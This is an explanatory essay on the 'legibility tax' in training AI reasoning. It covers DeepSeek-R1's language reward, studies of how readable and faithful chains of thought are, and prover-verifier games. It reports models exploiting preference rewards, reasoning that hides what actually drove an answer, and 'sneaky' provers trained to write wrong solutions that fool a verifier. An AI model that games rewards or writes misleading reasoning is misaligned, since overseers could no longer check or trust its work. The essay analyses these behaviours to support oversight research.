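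In that last round, DeepSeek also used reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible, while the safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer training led the model to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. A preference reward can apparently damage a model's reasoning even when it doesn't score that reasoning.

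### A reward for staying in one language

The language reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

Suppose the target language is English and 10 of the 200 words a model writes are Chinese. The language reward is 190/200, or 0.95, which DeepSeek added directly to the other rewards. Ignoring the format reward, this response earns 1.95 if its answer is right, while a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English earns 1.00. The model therefore gains much more from getting the answer right than from removing the last few Chinese words.

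However, the algorithm only compares responses to the same question. If all 16 are right, they all get the same accuracy reward. Suppose half of them are entirely in English and half have a language reward of 0.95. The total rewards are then 2.00 and 1.95, with an average of 1.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the English responses get an advantage of +1 and the mixed-language ones get −1. Correct answers get the same +1 when half the responses are right and nothing else varies.

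Now suppose that half the answers are right and that language mixing is unrelated to correctness. The standard deviation is about 0.5, so the gap in advantage between an English response and an equally correct mixed one is only 0.1, compared with 2 before. The language reward therefore has most of its effect on questions where every response is right or every response is wrong. This makes the model more readable on easy questions with little downside, but on very hard ones it could discourage a way of reasoning that might eventually have worked.

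Counting words is harder to exploit than a reward model's score, but it measures only a small part of legibility, since a rambling, confused page of English gets the maximum score.

### Scores at each stage

The table shows some of the scores in *DeepSeek-R1*. CNMO 2024 is a Chinese high school maths competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and IF-Eval tests how well a model follows instructions.

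| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Dev1 scored 19 and 30 points lower than R1-Zero on the two maths tests, but 7.5 points higher on the programming test. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small size of the first set of examples.

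DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand examples, without any reinforcement learning, whereas R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of it. Calling Dev1's lower score a fall is therefore a bit misleading, because Dev1 wasn't built from R1-Zero. The language reward can't have caused the gap either, since it was introduced after Dev1. Given how little training Dev1 had, 59.0% on AIME is arguably a good result for the rewritten reasoning.

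By the end, R1 was well ahead of R1-Zero on programming and instructions. Its lead of 1.9 points on AIME is worth about half a problem, since the competition has 30. But it was still more than nine points behind on CNMO and four behind on GPQA Diamond. These gaps might be the price of readable reasoning, but there are other explanations:

- DeepSeek spent about 101,000 hours of processor time on training R1-Zero and 41,000 on R1.
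- Late in its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per response, and its performance jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit to that level. The limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning was 32,768.
- Some of R1's training went on writing and other general tasks.

We also can't conclude from R1's gains in programming that a conversational style makes a model a better programmer, because R1's second fine-tuning set had more than 200,000 coding examples.

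DeepSeek could have measured the effect of the style by fine-tuning one copy of V3-Base on R1-Zero's original reasoning and another on rewritten versions of the same solutions, then training both in the same way, but the stage table includes no such pair of models.

### The language reward on its own

DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same rewritten examples. It trained this model by reinforcement learning with and without the reward. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas the model gradually mixed languages more without it. Maths scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly worse with the reward.

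This is much better evidence of a legibility tax than the stage table, because only the reward changed. The effect was slight, but DeepSeek measured it on a single small model, and only for the language reward, not for the rewriting or filtering. A larger model might depend on switching languages either more or less than this one did.

It's unclear why coding suffered. One possible reason is that programmers use English terms whatever language they speak, so a model that reasons about code in Chinese may lose reward for using the standard terms.

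The coding result also makes the stage table harder to use. If the language reward slightly hurt coding in R1 as well, something else must have raised R1's programming scores, and the table doesn't show the drop the reward caused.

### Writing "I" and earning trust

DeepSeek chose the first-person style mainly for product reasons, because users find it more intuitive and engaging. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It adds that the lively reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and doesn't mean the model has humanlike intelligence. According to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human after comments from peer reviewers.

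The training examples show why the warning is reasonable. To get short chains of thought for simple sums, DeepSeek gave V3 a sample in which someone asks for 5 + 4. The sample reasoning, written in the first person, sets out the need to add the two numbers, then starts with 5 and adds 4 to get 9. A model this large surely doesn't need those sentences to find the answer, but they look just like working that it does need.

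For general requests, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and some thought about who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs. It reports that these artificial chains of thought made the model better at interpreting requests, so they seem to do more than please the reader.

When R1 writes that it will check a result, this is somewhat weaker evidence of a useful check than when R1-Zero writes the same thing. R1-Zero picked up the habit while DeepSeek was rewarding it for correct answers, but R1 also learned it from text that people and another model had edited to sound like careful thinking. R1's own reinforcement learning may have made up for some of this.

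### Does mixing languages help?

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model that often mixes languages. The model switched between Chinese and English on 77.4% of 500 maths problems in Chinese, but on only 0.6% of the same problems in English. When the researchers blocked English words in its responses to the Chinese versions, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017).

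Some of the switches are easy to understand. In one, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. The word is a single token with a clear meaning, while the usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens and can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined". The model also used English for the names of theorems and methods. Bilingual people do much the same. At other times, the model got stuck and switched languages completely, often without finding the solution.

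On questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, though, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest it was stronger in Chinese on these questions but still tended to switch to English. They trained a small network to predict which switches would help, and used its predictions to block some switches and force others. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the 500 maths problems and 2.9 on the exam questions, but the gains varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1).

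A language reward probably reduces performance less than the 5.6-point drop suggests. Blocking words forces a model to change the sentence it was about to write, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce performance by itself. A model trained with a language reward has thousands of steps to learn to reason well in one language. That would fit with the much smaller drop in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

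Li and colleagues also examined a model at several points during reinforcement learning. It mixed languages more as training went on, and its mixed responses did better than its single-language responses to the same questions. Soubki and colleagues' rule about traits that correlate with reward would predict this.

One of their results seems to contradict DeepSeek. On the Chinese maths problems, R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its responses and R1 in 27.1%, although R1 was supposed to be the more consistent model. They suspect this is because they always took each model's most probable next word, which DeepSeek avoided in its own tests. But R1 wrote a smaller share of its text in the other language (0.38%, compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero). The language reward is based on word counts, not the number of switches, so R1 was better on the measure DeepSeek had trained it on. A reader might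 still find frequent short switches more distracting than one long one.

Accuracy and readability conflict more in languages other than English and Chinese. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* and found that models became more accurate when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese script. Such a restriction can improve accuracy if it pushes a model toward the languages it handles best, but it makes the reasoning harder for many users to read.

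Deliberately mixing languages may be a good compromise. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models trained to reason in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases, they did better than models that reasoned only in Korean or only in English. Reasoning only in Korean clearly reduced accuracy, though less so on questions about culture.

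*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarizes related work in which researchers prompted models to reason in a particular language. This made the reasoning easier to audit but less accurate, and accuracy fell most for languages with little training data. People who read only one of those languages also have the most to gain from reasoning they can check.

### What later open models do

DeepSeek was still using the language reward in December 2025. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists it alongside a reward for correct answers and a penalty for length. DeepSeek also ruled out very unlikely words when the model wrote its responses, and ruled out the same words when it updated the model. It found that this helped keep the language consistent. The method doesn't require anyone to judge how the reasoning reads.

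Korbak and colleagues' worry about lost steps applies to the length penalty. DeepSeek relaxed this penalty for an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That version also had different training data, so the relaxed penalty may not explain the result.

For its next model, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with an adapted version of the V3.2 method, then trained a single model to match their outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) doesn't mention a language reward for this training, so DeepSeek may have kept or dropped it. In V4's highest-effort mode, DeepSeek adds an instruction to take no shortcuts and to write out every intermediate step, every alternative considered and every idea rejected. DeepSeek does this to get better answers, though many evaluators would ask for the same thing.

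Li and colleagues suspect that the Qwen team, like DeepSeek, added some constraint on language when developing QwQ-32B, though they have no direct evidence. The final version switched languages on 29.2% of the Chinese maths problems, down from 77.4% for the preview, and the share of its text in the other language fell from 4.28% to 0.48%.

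## Which chains of thought readers find clear and which ones teach a model

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason in a conversational style that people would find natural. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati asked people to rate R1's chains of thought and three tidier versions of the same reasoning. Raters found R1's own text the least clear, but it was the best training material for three of the four small models in the study.

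### Four versions of the same reasoning

The questions came from CoTemp QA, a dataset in which each question gives dated facts about a person and asks what else was true at the same time. One lists posts supposedly held by Thomas Wenski and asks which one he held while he was auxiliary bishop. The answer is titular bishop, because both posts are dated 24 June 1997.

Bhambri and colleagues used four kinds of reasoning:

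- **Raw:** R1's own chain of thought, for questions it had answered correctly. On the Wenski question, R1 wrote about 270 words and went through nine other posts.
- **Summary:** a version of under 100 words by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.
- **Explanation:** an account by GPT-4o-mini of why the answer was right, written after seeing the question and R1's reasoning and answer.
- **Template:** two sentences filled in by a program. The first names how the two periods relate, and the second copies the fact that gives the answer. The Wenski template has fewer than 40 words.

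The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of reasoning and tested them on 950 new questions. Training on raw reasoning led to the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gained the most from it. Templates led to lower accuracy than summaries or explanations.

A different group of 25 people read each kind of reasoning for the same five questions, along with the facts and the model's answers. The table shows their ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is better in the first six rows and worse in the last three.

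| What people rated | Raw | Summary | Explanation | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped explain the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
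| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 4.84, so the figures are presumably averages. The raw reasoning scored significantly lower than each of the other three on every measure of clarity. It was not rated significantly more mentally demanding than the summaries (p = 0.055) or the explanations (p = 0.21), which is strange for gaps of more than 1.7 points on a five-point scale. The order of the ratings is probably more reliable than their exact values.

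Readers gave the templates 4.72 for having no major gaps, even though the templates leave out every comparison of dates. R1's reasoning makes those comparisons one by one and got 3.33. The readers had the facts in front of them and could check a template at a glance. So evaluators don't always prefer to see every step, at least when the question is easy for them.

Bhambri and colleagues group the ratings for gaps and for consistency with the facts under "faithfulness", but these ratings only measure how consistent the text seemed to a reader. Nobody tested whether the reasoning had produced the answer.

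### Was clarity the problem?

A developer who chose training examples by these ratings would have picked the templates and trained a less accurate model. This is a good reason not to choose training data by how clear it looks, but it doesn't show that clarity itself makes reasoning worse training data.

The four versions also differ in length and content. A model trained on R1's reasoning learns to go through the posts one at a time, and because it writes more, it gets more forward passes to compute with. A model trained on templates has to name the right fact almost immediately, and finding that fact is most of the problem. The templates quite possibly taught less because they left out the search.

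To separate these explanations, someone would have to rewrite R1's reasoning in clearer language while keeping every comparison and about the same length. If models learned less from the rewritten version, clarity would be a much more likely cause.

The three versions based on R1 also covered only questions that R1 had answered correctly, while a program can generate a template for any question, so the models may have trained on somewhat different questions. It's also hard to know how far the result extends, because the study used one dataset and no model above 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B was an exception even among the models tested.

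### Training on reasoning that is wrong

In a companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether the reasoning in the training examples has to be correct. They made incorrect templates that named the wrong relation between the periods and copied an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer. They also trained models on answers alone.

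The table shows how often the trained models answered correctly. MARCO has real search queries with long passages, and bAbI has simple tests of reading and deduction.

| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct templates | Incorrect templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
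| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Models trained on correct templates did better than those trained on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, so correctness may help somewhat. But models trained on answers alone did better than those trained on correct templates in all but the two MARCO rows. On CoTemp QA, training on the reasoning that people found clearest gave slightly worse results than training without reasoning.

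The models trained on incorrect templates often wrote nonsense and then answered correctly. For example, when asked where else Morus Hasratyan had worked during his time at Haigazian University, Llama-3.2-1B cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, several years too early, and then gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that such models learn the structure of the templates and ignore their meaning.

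That is plausible, and it fits with how well the models did without any reasoning. If a model can find the answer in one pass, it isn't using the text as memory, so errors in the text do little harm. The result is therefore weaker evidence about hard problems, where a model has to build on what it has written.

Bhambri and colleagues also checked whether models trained on incorrect templates were more likely to answer correctly when their reasoning was right. They found no statistically significant link and concluded that correct reasoning and correct answers are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a link doesn't prove there isn't one. The models' training examples also always paired wrong reasoning with a right answer, so training did little to link right reasoning to right answers.

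*Beyond Semantics* (2026), from the same group, tests models trained from scratch on maze problems. Models trained on reasoning about unrelated problems did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy without making the reasoning more valid. This is better evidence that useful training text needn't make sense to a reader, but mazes are very different from the tasks for which people want to read a model's reasoning.

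### Can people tell which steps mattered?

People who find a chain of thought clear may still misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), using easy maths problems and reasoning from R1 and Qwen3-32B. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the later one.

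The researchers then showed 80 people four earlier sentences and asked them to pick the only one that was a cause of the later sentence. As a hint, people also saw how the later sentence would begin without that cause. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a background in science or technology. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

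Accuracy was 37.8% for R1's reasoning and 20.9% for Qwen's. Qwen's figure is below chance, which suggests that something in its reasoning drew people to the wrong sentences. With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could also have caused this.

In one question on this test, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that caused this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The sentence restating the numbers wasn't the cause, because the model could still read them in the problem. Someone could follow the mathematics perfectly and still fail to predict that deleting the "Hmm" remark would change the later sentence. Low scores therefore show that people are bad at predicting what a model will write, but not that they misunderstand its argument.

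### Measuring a step by what happens after it

Du, Hoyle and colleagues use a measure tied to the final answer in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). They stop a model after each step and have it finish the solution 50 times. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is how much it changes the chance of reaching the model's original answer:

advantage = chance of that answer after the step − chance before the step

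In one geometry problem, two steps that look much alike to a reader had different effects on the model's chance of solving it. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which didn't change the chance. Later, it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42, because the model had found a sign error.

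Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are confident that it raises or lowers the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In most of their maths problems, very few steps were consequential. For Qwen3-1.7B without its long reasoning mode, about 2% were.

They then tested whether other models could find these steps by reading. Without special training, the best judge scored only about three times as high as chance on a standard measure of ranking, and about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the data would allow. Du and colleagues also trained models, called critics, to predict a step's importance from the text. The table shows how many of the steps these critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential.

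| | Incorrect solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| New responses from the training datasets | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| A dataset not used in training | 55–72% | 18–29% |
| Rough limit set by noise | 61–62% | 56–72% |

The critics came close to the limit on incorrect solutions but fell far short of it on correct ones. Du and colleagues warn that part of this difference may be an artefact, because the consequential step in an incorrect solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than an inconspicuous step that solves the problem.

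This is useful for finding errors in reasoning, but discouraging for anyone who wants to know why a correct solution worked. An evaluator who rewards the steps that look important in correct solutions will mostly reward steps that made no measurable difference. However, Du and colleagues tested only AI judges, so people might do better or worse.

A step can also be essential to an argument but have little or no advantage. In the eight-line solution to the opening problem, the last step requires 100 − 42. A competent model will do this subtraction nearly every time, so writing it down barely changes the chance of getting 58. A judge who marks the step as important because the algebra requires it will misjudge its advantage. Du and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which makes the low scores less damning.

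It also affects how to read another of their results. In its long reasoning mode, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the right answer at every point from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, compared with 24% without that mode. Du and colleagues describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But each of the 50 reruns includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high chance of success at the start may only mean that the model reliably works out the answer, and it could still need every line to do so.

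The measure is more informative when something outside the reasoning changes. Du and colleagues had the same model judge whether people had behaved badly in 100 real disputes. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the person had done nothing wrong, the model reached that verdict 95% of the time, up from 37% without the expert's opinion. The share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. With the expert's opinion, the model had usually settled on its answer early, however carefully it seemed to weigh the case afterwards.

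### One text for the model and another for the user

Bhambri and colleagues recommend using chains of thought only to improve performance and producing separate explanations for users. Developers could then reward the chain of thought for accuracy alone and the explanation for being easy to read, which would avoid the trade-off between accuracy and approval.

The ratings support this for readability. GPT-4o-mini's summaries scored about a point higher than R1's reasoning on most measures, and producing them didn't require changing how R1 reasoned. Some developers already do something similar. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss models write a chain of thought and a summary, and only the summary is meant for people.

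Separate texts don't fully protect the reasoning if one model writes both, as DeepSeek found when a reward for helpful summaries made a model worse at programming. The companion paper suggests that explanations may need separate training objectives or modules. (Prover-verifier games have led to one version of this, a separately trained translator.)

The main objection is that a separate explanation may not show how the model reached its answer. One of the five questions people rated was which posts Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he was in Canada's House of Commons. R1 compared the dates and gave two posts, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The explanation rejects Speaker of the Senate because nobody can sit in both chambers at once, leaving only Premier of Quebec as correct. R1's reasoning doesn't contain that argument, so a reader who saw only the explanation would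 misunderstand both R1's method and its answer.

The instructions may have encouraged this. For the explanations, GPT-4o-mini was told that the answer was correct and asked for the reasoning behind it, which invites a justification. For the summaries, it only had to condense R1's text, and the Chauveau summary keeps both posts. People also rated the summaries higher than the explanations on every measure of clarity except consistency with the facts. A summary therefore seems the better choice, but it can only be as faithful as the text it condenses, so an accurate summary of Llama's reasoning about Morus Hasratyan would still cite the wrong job.

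A clear summary of a model's reasoning may not help users much. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems from a law school admission test with an AI model's help. Those who saw a summary of its reasoning did about as well as those who saw only its answers.

How much the objection matters depends on what the reader needs. Someone checking a proof can verify each step, however the model found the result. But an explanation can be correct in every line and still leave out a hidden influence on a decision, so a reader looking for that influence needs access to the working text, even if it is tiring to read.

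Overseers can also test the explanation. If it is that Wenski was titular bishop because the two dates match, they can change one date and ask again. If the model still answers "titular bishop", the matching dates probably weren't the reason.

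## Prover-verifier games: training solutions to be easy to check

People's ratings show whether reasoning seems clear to them, but not whether they would notice a mistake in it. Researchers can test whether they would by showing them right and wrong solutions and asking which are which. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used this test to measure a legibility tax. They worked with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems that today's models solve easily, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The experiment is still useful because it measured both how often a model was right and how well people could check its solutions.

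### Right answers that people couldn't check

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model by rewarding only correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

To measure legibility, the researchers had 75 people judge a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from different points in training. Each person had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. One solution worked out the weights of five animals from a chain of comparisons and added them up.

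OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging the outcome-only model's solutions as judging the starting model's, and took longer to judge them correctly. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

The time limit probably exaggerates the effect, because a solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read than one that works through it once. With ten minutes, people might have been able to check the solutions that were only long, but probably not the unintelligible ones.

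### How the game works

In a prover-verifier game, one model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Depending on its instructions, the same prover model should write either correct solutions that convince the verifier (the "helpful" role) or incorrect solutions that do so (the "sneaky" role).

Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and learns to give the correct one a higher score.
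2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in both roles, using the verifier's scores and the known answers.

The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, then go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models start again from their original versions, so only the data carries over. The prover and the verifier train on different problems.

The aim is a pair of properties that together define checkability:

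- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A useful verifier must both accept correct solutions (completeness) and reject incorrect ones (soundness), since it could achieve either alone by accepting or rejecting everything. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised game where the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond, a stable outcome exists exactly when a verifier can have both properties. Real models and people make mistakes, so the researchers looked for verifiers that approximate these properties, for example by taking longer to fool.

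### One round with invented scores

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is 45. Suppose the prover writes four solutions and the verifier's scores average zero. (In the real game, the average comes off each score first, and each role has its own batch of solutions.)

The reward for a solution that scores above average is its score if the solution fits the prover's role, and the negative of its score if it doesn't. Every other solution gets a reward of −1.

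| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps to 45 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Clear steps, but with 5 × 9 = 36 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tangled steps to 45 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Tangled steps to 33 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Training makes the helpful prover write more solutions like the first and the sneaky prover more like the second. The next verifier is trained on sneaky solutions to its own set of problems, which contain similar slips, and learns to give them low scores. If its score for the answer of 36 falls below average, the sneaky prover now gets −1 for that solution, and training pushes it toward other errors.

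OpenAI gives an example with real mistakes but made-up scores. In the first round, the sneaky prover answered 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to compare them with the problem to find the error.

The helpful prover is penalised more for reaching the right answer through tangled steps (−1) than for reaching the wrong one through clear steps (−0.5). The idealised game requires the opposite order, but Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritised convincing the verifier. They also tried a reward closer to the theory, in which a solution that fit the prover's role earned the verifier's score and any other got −2, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers soon settled into different styles, so the verifier could identify which prover had written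 a solution without checking the maths.

Some evidence supports this. Under the reward in the table, a very small model trained to guess which prover had written a solution was almost perfect in the first round but close to chance by the last. Under the other reward, the two provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

### Half the gain in accuracy

By the end of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate than that model. But its accuracy had improved only about half as much as it did with the outcome reward alone. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. A later paper on the same method reports accuracy of about 60% with the game and about 80% with the outcome reward alone, which would make the loss about 20 percentage points.

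People took no part in the training, but they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. This is the most encouraging result, because training against a small model is much cheaper than paying people to grade solutions. It also suggests that small models and hurried people find some of the same things hard to check.

The verifiers became harder to fool as well. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them, these needed more and more training to find a weakness. With a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, none succeeded after the first round within 8,000 training steps. (Size here means the computing power used to pretrain each model.)

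The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. GPT-4 rated the average passage in its later solutions as more valid but still rated the worst passage very low, so the flaws had become concentrated in fewer passages. People also judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, but that result comes from a flawed pilot study. Ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have improved their judgment and made the decline look smaller than it was.

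Training went similarly when the verifier was between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size, but became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. In one sample, the prover answered the question about Shawna's father with paragraphs about "useful notations", turned the ages into dollars, and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

A verifier as large as the prover also failed. The prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. A verifier that can nearly solve the problem alone also needs a readable solution less. They acknowledge that better training settings might have made both sizes of verifier work. If better settings wouldn't have helped, people could fail as the tiny verifier did once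 models become much more capable than they are.

There are several reasons to think the tax could be smaller than it looks:

- The prover had to solve the problem and present the solution in the same text.
- The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because it was the same model as the sneaky one.
- The researchers could have stopped the outcome-only training earlier, at a less accurate but more legible point, though they knew of no principled way to choose it.

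However, the problems were easy and had fairly standard solutions. The legibility tax could be larger on harder problems, because more of the useful reasoning might be difficult to present to a small verifier.

### Why checkable doesn't mean likeable or faithful

The verifier is trained only on whether answers are right, so it has no built-in preference for full steps or a friendly tone, and should favour them only if they help it tell right solutions from wrong ones. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, it isn't instructed to reject correct steps that are slow to check, though it might still give a correct leap in reasoning a low score if it couldn't distinguish that leap from a wrong one.

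A style that readers like may also make wrong solutions more convincing. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. They looked at wrong answers to grade-school problems that raters, themselves language models, had accepted when they saw the answer alone. The model's explanations led raters to catch 72% of these errors before it was trained on preferences between responses, and 60% afterwards. The later model may have made fewer easy mistakes, which could explain part of the drop.

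Zhu and colleagues then rewrote explanations from three models as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language. On the grade-school problems, every rewrite made it harder for raters to tell right answers from wrong ones, and on competition problems the effects were small and mixed. Showing raters where a solution disagreed with other attempts at the same problem worked better, because it gave them new information.

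Explanations may add little for people who can check an answer themselves. In a small part of the same study, 19 students judged competition answers correctly 84% of the time without an explanation and 81% with one.

The game also doesn't make solutions faithful. A prover that guesses 3 and 7 for the opening problem and then writes out clean algebra can earn the full reward. Kirchner and colleagues state that legibility is about whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the model found it.

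The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier regardless of whether the answer was right, which is close to a pure preference reward. They let each round continue until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then trained the next verifier to spot the bad solutions. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This result comes from the same flawed pilot.

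### Solving first and translating afterwards

If the tax comes from requiring one text to both reach the right answer and be easy to check, developers could give each job to a separate model. Kirchner and colleagues proposed this, and Kim and Lee (2026) tried it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only to get right answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work without changing its answer, so that a small verifier could check it. A sneaky translator learned to argue for wrong answers.

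The solvers and translators started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on outcomes | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have lost much accuracy. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it means only that the two answers match, so a translator that replaced every line of the solver's reasoning and kept the answer would still count as faithful.

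The gap between the new game and the ordinary one probably overstates the advantage of using a separate translator. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and rewards, and it ran for four rounds, while the new game ran for eight. They also note that the ordinary prover had no chain of thought before its proof. Letting it think privately first might have removed much of the legibility tax without a translator.

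The evidence about legibility has a bigger gap, because Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured. In their example, the task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver wrote that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. In the eighth round, the translator gave 42 for yesterday, 126 for today and 168 as the answer, but left out the addition.

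The sneaky translator's solution to this problem contained the same two steps and gave 126 as the answer. The two solutions differ only in their last line, so to tell them apart, a verifier must work out for itself that the two numbers need adding. An adult can easily fill in one step of a two-step problem, but if translators drop steps like this from harder solutions, those solutions will be shorter without being easier to check, though one example isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

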